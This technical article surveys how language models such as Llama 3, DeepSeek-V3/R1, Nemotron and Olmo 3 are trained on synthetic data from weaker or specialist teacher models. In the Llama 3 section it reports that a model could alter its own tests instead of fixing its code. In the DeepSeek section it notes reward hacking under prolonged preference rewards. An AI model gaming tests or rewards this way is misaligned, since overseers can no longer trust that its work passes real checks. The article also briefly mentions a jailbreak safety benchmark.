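Meta had used a similar method a year earlier for Llama 3, which needed training examples with up to 128,000 tokens of context, too long for people to annotate practically. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an earlier version of Llama 3 wrote questions and answers from randomly selected 8,000-token pieces of long documents. Meta then trained the final model on those questions and answers with the entire document as context. For summaries, a version with an 8,000-token context summarised each piece and then summarised the summaries. Meta found that making this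 material 0.1% of the finetuning mix gave the best balance between performance on long-context and short-context tasks.

### What Llama 3 405B gained from its own output

Meta's 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on code written by a larger model. The 405B model had no larger model to learn from, and Meta found in initial experiments that training it on its own output was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)".

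*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes how a model that trains mainly on its own text, with no outside signal, sees too few of the rarer patterns in language and reinforces its own errors. Mixing in human-written data at each round of training can reduce the damage.

Meta ran code as an outside check on the programming data that Llama 3 generated. The model wrote problems based on random snippets of real code, solved them and wrote tests for its solutions. If a solution failed a syntax check or a test, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all. It repeated the process over several rounds, using each improved model to generate the next round's data.

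The checks were imperfect because the same model wrote the solutions and the tests, and it could change a test instead of fixing its code. If a solution and its test shared a misunderstanding, an incorrect solution would pass. Still, the program had to run, which the model's own assessment of its work could not guarantee.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models each supplied training data to the other. V3 came out in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, came out the following month. *DeepSeek* (2025), an overview of the company's models, says V3's supervised finetuning set had 1.5 million examples. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names two sources for those examples.

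The reasoning examples began with an internal version of R1. Its answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek used them to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and code. Those models generated the final examples, which DeepSeek then filtered. The teachers were stronger than the student at the task being taught. Training the older V2.5 on data of this kind raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2 and made its answers about twice as long.

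DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the rest of V3's finetuning examples, which covered creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. V2.5 was weaker in all three senses. It had 236 billion parameters to V3's 671 billion, belonged to the previous generation and scored lower on nearly every benchmark, including AlpacaEval 2.0, where it scored 50.5 to V3's 70.0. V3 also had a better base model and went through reinforcement learning, so the finetuning examples explain at most part of the difference.

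*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1's training drew on V3. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning, with programs checking the answers. R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand more readable examples, many of them filtered output from R1-Zero.

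DeepSeek trained R1 partly on about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by an earlier checkpoint, which had been through a round of reinforcement learning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek kept only correct answers and took another 200,000 or so examples on other subjects from V3's finetuning data or from V3 itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that DeepSeek then trained a fresh copy of V3's base model on the combined set and finished with more reinforcement learning. The checkpoint that generated the reasoning examples was the same size as the model trained on them and came from the same base model.

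The V3 examples came from a weaker model than R1. V3 is the same size as R1 but scores 39.2 on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8. In Alibaba's tests, R1 also outscored V3 by 85.5 to 74.0 on a benchmark of creative writing, the kind of work V3 had demonstrated for it.

DeepSeek-V3 also helped train R1's reward model by judging 66,000 pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. DeepSeek used rewards learned from preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

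### Specialists and the reports of 2026

Some teacher models that seem weaker than their students are specialists. To make a code expert, Meta took a copy of Llama 3 partway through pretraining and trained it on a trillion more tokens, mostly code. The expert then helped write coding examples for training Llama 3. It may have been worse than the final model at general conversation, but it was used to teach its strongest subject, code.

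DeepSeek relied on specialists even more in 2026. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained more than ten models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and merged their abilities into one student through on-policy distillation. The student minimised

loss = sum over specialists of weight × KL(student ‖ specialist)

where each KL divergence compares the two models' token probabilities. Each specialist started from a base model like the student's own, so the teachers were not smaller, and each was presumably at least as good as the student in its own field.

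DeepSeek does not report using an older model to write V4's pretraining text. It reports filtering mass-produced pages out of the web data to avoid the narrowing that comes from training on machine-written text. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* relies heavily on automatically generated tasks with reference solutions, but its account of post-training does not name the models that wrote them.

In the Apertus 1.5 project, also from 2026, the writer Qwen3.6-27B was smaller than its 70B student but probably more capable. The clearest examples of a weaker writer are therefore from 2023 to 2025:

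| Student | Writer | What it wrote | Amount | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama Instruct | Code Llama 7B | Tests and solutions | Ten solutions per problem | Running the code |
| Llama 3 | Earlier Llama 3 versions | Long-document exercises | 0.1% of finetuning data | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Writing, role-play, simple answers | Part of 1.5 million examples | Human annotators |
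| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning answers | Up to about 200,000 examples | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 models | Pretraining text | Trillions of tokens | Quality and safety labels |
| Qwen3-235B | QwQ-32B | First reasoning examples | Not disclosed | Known answers, further filters |
| Olmo 3 32B | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Long-context exercises | About 16 billion tokens, with documents | Not disclosed |

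### Rejection sampling

Filtering can make training data much more accurate than the model that wrote it. The usual method is rejection sampling, in which a model answers each problem several times and the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives an early example, a 2022 method called STaR that trained on a model's successful explanations. *Code Llama* (2023) describes how Meta's 7B model wrote tests and ten solutions for each programming problem. Meta then ran the code to select solutions for training the whole family of assistants, which had up to 34 billion parameters at release.

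Suppose a teacher is right 30% of the time and answers each problem eight times. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 = 1 − 0.058 = 94%

Although the teacher gets 70% of its attempts wrong, the developer ends up with correct answers to 94% of the problems. Training the student on these answers leaves out the teacher's failed attempts.

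Real attempts aren't independent in this way, because some problems are harder than others and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A teacher with an average success rate of 30% might have a profile like this:

| Share of problems | Success rate per attempt | Problems with a correct answer after eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 30% | 58% |

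Coverage falls from 94% to 58%, and more attempts would barely raise it because the model can't solve the hardest problems however many times it tries. The easiest fifth of the problems also supplies 60% of the correct answers, so a developer who keeps every correct answer will train the student mostly on easy material. In practice, Alibaba found that QwQ-32B repeatedly failed on some problems.

Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the difficult prompts. Meta recovered the performance by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

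A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Alibaba therefore removed answers that looked like guesswork, and Meta trained reward models to find errors in the intermediate steps of mathematical solutions.

### How a student gets past its teacher

Rejection sampling doesn't explain how a student can solve problems its teacher never solved, so the student must have a source of ability other than the teacher's answers. One such source is a better base model, as in the elicitation account of weak-to-strong generalization. Another is reinforcement learning, which lets the student find solutions that aren't in any examples. Qwen3's flagship had both, and its AIME scores suggest that reinforcement learning was the decisive factor in competition mathematics.

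Microsoft's phi-4 shows that even a model with only 14 billion parameters can outperform its teacher in some areas. Synthetic data played a large part throughout its training. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, but that phi-4 "substantially surpasses its teacher model" at answering science and mathematics questions. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), several model instances worked together to write the synthetic data and revised their own drafts, so the text could be better than a single response from GPT-4.

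OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but GPT-4 is almost certainly much larger than phi-4 and was the stronger model overall. Phi-4 is therefore not an example of weak-to-strong supervision in the usual sense, but it does show that a student trained on a teacher's text can outscore the teacher on a benchmark. Abdin and colleagues credit both their data generation and their post-training for this result, and the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how much each contributed.

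## How did Nvidia use weaker models to align Nemotron-4 340B?

Nvidia used a smaller outside model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, to write the first training conversations for Nemotron-4 340B. The resulting assistant outperformed Mixtral, and Nvidia used it to write the data for a later version. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls this procedure Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment and names OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment as its inspiration. However, Nvidia did not publish the comparisons that would show how much Mixtral's data contributed.

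### Two rounds of alignment

According to the model card, Nvidia's *Nemotron-4-340B-Base*, pretraining ran from December 2023, the month OpenAI published its experiment, to May 2024. Nvidia did not wait for it to finish. It aligned unfinished checkpoints along the way:

1. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct wrote dialogues and preference data. Nvidia chose it because it was strong for its time and had a permissive licence.
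2. Nvidia used this data for supervised finetuning and preference tuning of a checkpoint called 340B-Interm-1-Base. The checkpoint was already better than Mixtral's base model, and the assistant it became, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, was better than Mixtral's assistant.
3. 340B-Interm-1-Instruct replaced Mixtral as the writer and produced data of higher quality.
4. Nvidia used the new data to align a later checkpoint, 340B-Interm-2-Base.

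Nvidia defines "weak" and "strong" by a combination of benchmark results, regardless of size. Mixtral, with about 47 billion parameters, was both weaker and much smaller than its student. The second teacher was the same size as its student and was weaker only because it came from an earlier point in the same pretraining run.

Nvidia concludes from these rounds that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model", and says the student surpassed the first teacher by a significant margin. The report's main text gives no scores for Mixtral 8x7B or either intermediate assistant, so the size of the margin is unknown. In a human evaluation on 136 prompts, the finished model beat a November 2023 version of GPT-4 in 28% of comparisons, tied in 47% and lost in 25%. By then it had been through more rounds of data generation than the two Nvidia describes.

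### What the teachers wrote

Mixtral wrote many of the questions as well as the answers. Nvidia prompted it for broad topics, then for subtopics, and added some topics by hand to reach about 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions on each topic, then made them more specific because the first versions were usually very short. It also wrote questions from about 17,000 mathematics keywords and about 12,000 programming keywords.

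Nvidia also took real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Mixtral's answers to these requests got lower helpfulness scores on average than its answers to the prompts it had written itself. Nvidia infers that real users ask harder questions than Mixtral writes, which is a good reason not to use only prompts written by a weaker model.

Each synthetic dialogue had three turns, with one model alternating between the roles of user and assistant. Nvidia gave the simulated user an explicit personality and deleted its polite phrases, such as thanks, to make it sound more like a real user.

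For the preference data, several intermediate models answered each prompt. To make some of the pairs harder, Nvidia took all the answers from whichever model scored best at the time on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The weakest teacher therefore probably had its greatest influence in supervised finetuning.

The final model trained on about 800,000 coding examples, then 200,000 general ones, then two preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000. People annotated about 20,000 examples for the project, half for supervised finetuning and half for the reward model and preference tuning. If the four sets don't overlap, those 20,000 examples equal about 1.4% of the total, which is consistent with Nvidia's statement that over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic. Nvidia also added existing public datasets for skills such as answering questions about documents. People had annotated some of these datasets,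 but the 20,000 doesn't seem to include them.

### The reward model that filtered the data

Nvidia first had a language model compare pairs of answers. To reduce the model's bias towards whichever answer came first, Nvidia ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and kept only the pairs for which both runs gave the same result. Nvidia later switched to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model built on the 340B base model and trained on HelpSteer2, a set of 10,000 human-annotated examples.

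The reward model predicts five separate ratings for each answer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) instead of learning which of two answers people prefer. A weighted sum of the ratings gives the overall score. Nvidia found that this approach made it easier to tell real helpfulness from length.

On the hard chat comparisons in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time. The language-model judge used earlier did so 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although discarding its inconsistent verdicts may have removed some of the errors. On a group of older preference datasets, the reward model scored 67.4%, compared with 78.2% for a reward model from Cohere. Nvidia attributes the lower score to not having trained on those datasets.

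The reward model had three jobs. It removed low-scoring dialogues, ranked answers for preference tuning, and supplied the scores for a new training method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the order of two answers and keeps pushing them apart, even if the rejected answer was nearly as good. RPO instead minimises

loss = distance(policy's gap between the answers, η × reward model's gap between them)

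The policy's gap measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Nvidia set η to 1, so if the reward model scores two answers 3.4 and 3.0, the loss is lowest when the policy's gap is 0.4 and rises if the gap grows larger. The policy therefore learns from the size of the score difference as well as from which answer scored higher.

The finished reward model cannot have filtered Mixtral's first batch of data before the first round, because the reward model's base model was still in training. An earlier version may have done so, but Nvidia says it used the language-model judge for the early preference datasets. Strong filtering therefore explains the final model's quality better than it explains why the first student beat Mixtral.

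### How much of this is weak-to-strong generalization?

In the first round, as in the 2023 experiment, a model with better pretraining learned from a weaker model and outperformed it. But Nvidia has no ceiling model to compare with, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) cannot be calculated.

The student also had help that did not come from a weak teacher. Where a prompt had a known answer or a program could check the response, Nvidia used that to choose between answers. Its scores for successive stages of the final model's training suggest that this mattered:

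| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on code | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| General finetuning | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 61.7 |
| First round of RPO | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 78.2 |
| Third round of RPO | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 79.9 |

The largest gains after general finetuning were 18.5 points on IFEval and 4.4 points on GSM8K. Nvidia's preference data included the GSM8K training problems with their known answers, as well as program-checkable instructions built from the same templates as IFEval. Nvidia therefore depended least on a model's judgment for these tasks.

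Nvidia offers two explanations for the improvement from round to round. With the same data, a better base model gives a better assistant, and with the same base model, better data does. Both are plausible, but the two rounds changed the base model and the data together:

| | Data from Mixtral | Data from 340B-Interm-1-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 340B-Interm-1-Base | First round | No published result |
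| 340B-Interm-2-Base | No published result | Second round |

Training each checkpoint on the other teacher's data as well would separate the effect of the checkpoint from that of the teacher. If the later checkpoint did as well on Mixtral's data as on the second teacher's, changing teachers would have added nothing.

Nvidia could test the filter by training one student on the dialogues the reward model selected and another on the same number chosen at random. It could test whether Mixtral's data helped by aligning the first checkpoint on the 10,000 human examples alone. If that student also beat Mixtral, a win over Mixtral would be little evidence that the data helped. Training the same checkpoint on the best available human or model-written answers would provide the missing upper bound for comparison.

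### When teacher and student make different mistakes

Even without those experiments, research on smaller models gives some idea of what a weak teacher can add. Goel and colleagues, who found that students learn some new knowledge from weak teachers, also looked for a way to predict the gain before training. They measured the similarity of two models with a statistic called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

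CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two equally accurate models whose mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each model assigns an average probability of 70% to the correct answer on yes-or-no questions. Chance agreement is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If observed agreement is 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

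The less similar the teacher and student were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which would account for about 12% of the remaining variation. This was still statistically significant, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause. That would require making a model less similar to another without making it worse.

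They also argue that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of students trained on correct labels, is too low. Training on weak labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, and training on correct labels raised it by 11.2. The gain would be 14.1 points if a student could answer every question that either its teacher or the student trained on correct labels answered correctly. The teachers scored 4.1 points above the untrained students, so PGR computed from these averages is 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one.

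For Nemotron, this suggests that the two teachers had different strengths. Mixtral came from another developer, so its mistakes were probably less like the student's. The second teacher was more capable, but it shared most of its pretraining with the student and probably made many of the same mistakes. The student may therefore have had less to learn from it. If so, the second round's gains came mainly from better pretraining and cleaner data. This is a guess, since Goel and colleagues studied classification with students of 7 to 9 billion parameters, not dialogue writing at 340 billion.

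Similarity between models may also affect the filter. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers and found that they favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Nemotron's reward model and policy share a base model, so the reward model might miss the policy's characteristic mistakes. The reward model's human training data could reduce that risk, and Goel and colleagues did not test trained reward models.

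### What pretraining contributes

Nvidia aligned successive checkpoints from one pretraining run. Yao and colleagues later did the same with hundreds of much smaller checkpoints. They also gave a mathematical account of why a student needs pretraining to beat its teacher and why it then levels off, which treats learning a task as finding the right direction in a high-dimensional space.

A student that starts in a random direction makes no progress in this model, even with correct labels, because the noise in individual examples drowns out the signal. Pretraining supplies a better starting direction. If that is close enough to the right one, weak labels can pull the student closer, and its expected squared distance from the right direction settles at no more than about

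7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ sets the size of the training steps, G bounds the noise in individual examples, μ measures how strongly correct labels would move the student in the right direction, and φ bounds the teacher's systematic bias. Halving φ cuts the second term by three-quarters, which would be a reason to replace Mixtral with a better teacher once one was available, as Nvidia did.

The formula limits how bad the student can be, so it doesn't prove that a biased teacher must hold its student back. In simulations, though, students with a good start overtook the teacher, levelled off, and drifted back towards its performance if training went on too long. This suggests that the teacher does set some limit, though it may be higher than the teacher's own performance.

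Yao and colleagues modelled pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most. This simplification leaves out most of what happens in a language model. In real models, they found that the accuracy of a linear classifier on a snapshot's internal activations predicted how well the weakly taught student would do. For Pythia on harmlessness judgements, classifier accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student performance. This close relationship is less surprising because the student was itself a linear layer on top of the same frozen network.

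A second theoretical paper from May 2026, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describes a different way to surpass a teacher. The teacher is a small network that knows one task. The student has learned from pretraining roughly where to look for the feature the task depends on, but not the feature itself. The paper proves that the student can find the feature from weak labels while keeping its other abilities, though the teacher's errors limit how precisely it does so. The student therefore ends up better overall because it can do things the teacher can't, even if it doesn't necessarily do the taught task better.

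Simulations matched the proof. The student's neurons for the taught task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct feature, where 1 is perfect, and its neurons for another task stayed close to 1 with theirs. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels pulled the second group towards the taught task, and the student lost what it had learned about the other task. The evidence is limited to two-layer networks and synthetic data. The proof also assumes that the student chooses its own training inputs, whereas Mixtral wrote many of Nemotron's.

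This may still be the best description of Nemotron's first round. Mixtral's outputs could teach the student how an assistant behaves, while the knowledge in its answers could come from its own, better pretraining. The final model's scores fit that account, because MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, rose by only 0.4 points after general finetuning. The base model had already scored 81.1 on a version of the test with five worked examples.

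### What later Nemotron models kept

In 2025, Nvidia reused much of this pipeline but chose a stronger main teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which was one of the strongest open models of the time. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes reasoning models with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters, built from Meta's Llama 3 models. Nvidia generated prompts with its 2024 method, using Nemotron-4 340B to supply topics for science questions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning examples.

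Smaller models still helped train the 253B one:

- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each mathematics problem 64 times without long reasoning, and Nvidia kept the solutions that reached the expected answer. Mathematics examples without long reasoning made up 60% of the 33 million in the dataset.
- A 70B reward model picked the best of DeepSeek-R1's answers to general prompts, and later scored the 253B policy in a short reinforcement learning run.
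- The 49B Nemotron model attempted reinforcement learning problems eight times each, and Nvidia dropped those it solved at least 75% of the time.

Nvidia also changed its view of the teacher. In 2024 it said that the teacher does not limit how good the student can become, but it later wrote that distillation "inherently sets an upper bound on the student's performance", particularly when the student has the better base model. With supervised finetuning alone, the 253B model approached DeepSeek-R1's performance but did not exceed it. After reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, it outperformed R1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

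The two statements conflict if read literally, because the 2024 student also had a better base model than its teacher and still outperformed it. But R1 was much harder to outperform than Mixtral, and the 2024 student went through preference tuning as well as imitation. The 2025 result suggests that imitation alone does not explain the 2024 student's success.

By 2026 Nvidia was using reward models at least as large as the policy. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a 235B generative reward model for a 120B policy, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a 550B generative reward model for a 550B policy.

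Nvidia still used other developers' models to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to the 754B GLM 5.1. GPT-OSS-120B, which has less than a quarter of Ultra's parameters, generated the examples that introduced a medium-effort reasoning mode. Nvidia then improved that mode with reinforcement learning. For coding tasks, Nvidia discarded attempts that broke certain rules or got stuck in loops of editing and testing, even if they eventually succeeded.

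A smaller model also wrote some of Ultra's pretraining text. Qwen3-30B-A3B turned factual statements from Wikipedia articles into questions. Adding these questions raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the factual test SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%. Nvidia measured this gain on Nemotron 3 Nano, which is about the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the benefit to a 550B model is unknown.

For Ultra, Nvidia replaced the 2024 loop, in which one general assistant taught the next. It trained more than ten specialised teachers and merged their abilities into Ultra through on-policy distillation, much as DeepSeek did for V4. In both cases, the teachers were specialists rather than weaker models.

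*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more limited use of an outside model. To train a chat specialist, Nvidia had a reward model compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B. The policy was trained to beat Gemma's answers rather than imitate them.

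## Can the difference between two weak models train a stronger one?

The difference between two weak models can improve a stronger one, but this doesn't work for every strong model or every weak pair. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prefer a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's. Its average score on eleven benchmarks rose by about six points, as much as it did with data built with GPT-4o's help. The Allen Institute then adopted the method for Olmo 3, but used a strong model to write the preferred answers. In experiments from 2026, some of the trained models improved little or got worse, apparently because they learned the formatting habits of the models that wrote the answers.

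### Learning a direction

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen answer in preference tuning doesn't need to be better than what the student would write, though developers usually try to make it so. They have a weak model write the chosen answer and an even weaker model write the rejected one. They hypothesize that the student can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, even when imitating the chosen answer would make the student worse.

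The loss that DPO minimises shows how this could work:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (change in log-probability of the chosen answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer))

Both changes are relative to the student's starting point, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A mistake that appears in both answers affects both terms about equally and largely cancels out. Supervised finetuning has no term for a rejected answer, so the student copies the weak answer's faults along with its strengths.

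One of Geng and colleagues' experiments used something they could count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers to a set of test prompts. They trained copies of it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | | 24.6 |
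| Imitation | 3 | | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered its heading count, because it usually writes more than three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the count to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The controls in the last two rows confirm that the increase came from the direction of the preference. The example also shows that the method can overshoot, because the pairs specify the direction of change but not how far the student should go.

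Two other tests used real differences in quality. In one, a pilot study, the team started with UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed every answer written by models that people rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training. The score fell to 56.1 when they trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, and rose to 64.5 when they instead trained it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones.

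In the other test, the same 8B model learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average rose to 64.3. Imitating its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and preferring the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. All the DPO changes here are under a point, so the evidence for delta learning as a practical method comes mainly from a larger experiment.

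### Matching data built with GPT-4o

Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute. To build its preference data, the institute collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The researchers used no judge and assumed the larger model's answer was better. When a 3B model wrote the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

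| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen answers 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original data. The result also held for a second student, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own original preference data.

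Whether Qwen2.5 3B was weaker than the student depends on the benchmark. Their averages were almost equal, but the 3B model scored higher on seven of the eleven tests, including MATH, where it scored 63.1 to the student's 31.2. Some of the student's gain in mathematics could therefore come from learning from a model that was better at it. The gain in instruction following is harder to explain this way, because the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval, while the 3B model scored only 64.0.

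The 1.5B model is a better example of a weak teacher because it trailed the student by more than 11 points on average and beat it only on MATH. The student still gained 2.1 points from it, although almost 40% of that gain came from MATH.

The seemingly crude assumption that the larger model always writes the better answer did not hurt the student's results here. GPT-4o agreed with the assumption on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Training the student on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average of 62.9, slightly lower than with labels based on size.

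### How two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let a, b and s be the cosines of that angle for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The cosine is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random.

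Each training step moves the student towards the stronger teacher's direction and away from the weaker teacher's. Both teachers may point well away from the correct direction, but the stronger one points closer to it, so the step from the weaker to the stronger contains some movement the right way. Training initially improves the student if

(a − b)(1 − s²) − s × overlap > 0

The first term is the useful signal. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If the overlap is large, training reinforces mistakes the student already makes.

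Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and the student is 80% accurate. Their cosines are about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.81, so the useful signal is about 0.10. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs like this one would improve the student.

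The useful signal shrinks as the student gets better. For a student that is 95% accurate, the same two teachers provide about a fourteenth as much signal. Training for too long also hurts the student, because it eventually fits the teachers' errors.

The 90% figure assumes that the teachers' errors are random, which is doubtful for language models. Models from different developers learn from much of the same web text and often make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found when they measured model similarity. The overlap between a real student and its teachers could therefore be much larger than in the proof. The theory shows that weak teachers can help, but not how likely any particular pair is to do so.

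### Where the gains stop

The benefit of a wider gap between the teachers levelled off in practice, although in the theory a wider gap is always better. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o score a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then stayed roughly flat.

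The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly when the model that wrote them was much weaker than the student. Once that model was about as good as the student, using a better one added little. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers even gave a larger gain than training it to imitate the 72B model's answers. That comparison may slightly understate the value of imitation, because the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already been finetuned on answers from people and from GPT-4o.

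Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than before training. In each case DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones, which it can do because its loss depends only on the gap between them. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to avoid both kinds of answer, even though they were far better than its own.

A larger model can also be worse in some respects than a smaller one from the same family, and then the pairs teach the worse behavior. For example, on the safety test Do-Anything-Now, whose prompts try to talk a model out of its rules, Qwen2.5 3B scored 49.0 and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 77.7. After learning to prefer the 3B model's answers, Tülu fell from 87.7 to 62.3. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 68.7, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop. A developer who chooses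 pairs by their effect on mathematics and coding scores would not notice this loss.

### Olmo 3's reasoning model

The Allen Institute used delta learning on a much larger scale for Olmo 3, which came out in late 2025. Geng and several co-authors also worked on Olmo 3, so this was not an independent endorsement.

The reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, had already trained on more than two million examples of long reasoning, many of them from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues found that training it further to imitate reasoning from Qwen3-32B made it worse. So they built preference pairs instead, with the same Qwen3-32B answers as the chosen responses and answers from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. The usual approach of scoring answers from a large pool of models was less practical because few open models showed their reasoning.

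The table gives the average on ten benchmarks and three of the individual scores for a development version of the 7B model. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
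| Student after imitating the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Student after preferring them to the rejected answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitation lowered all ten scores. Preference tuning raised the average by 2.6 points, with large gains in mathematics and programming, but it hurt instruction following slightly more than imitation did.

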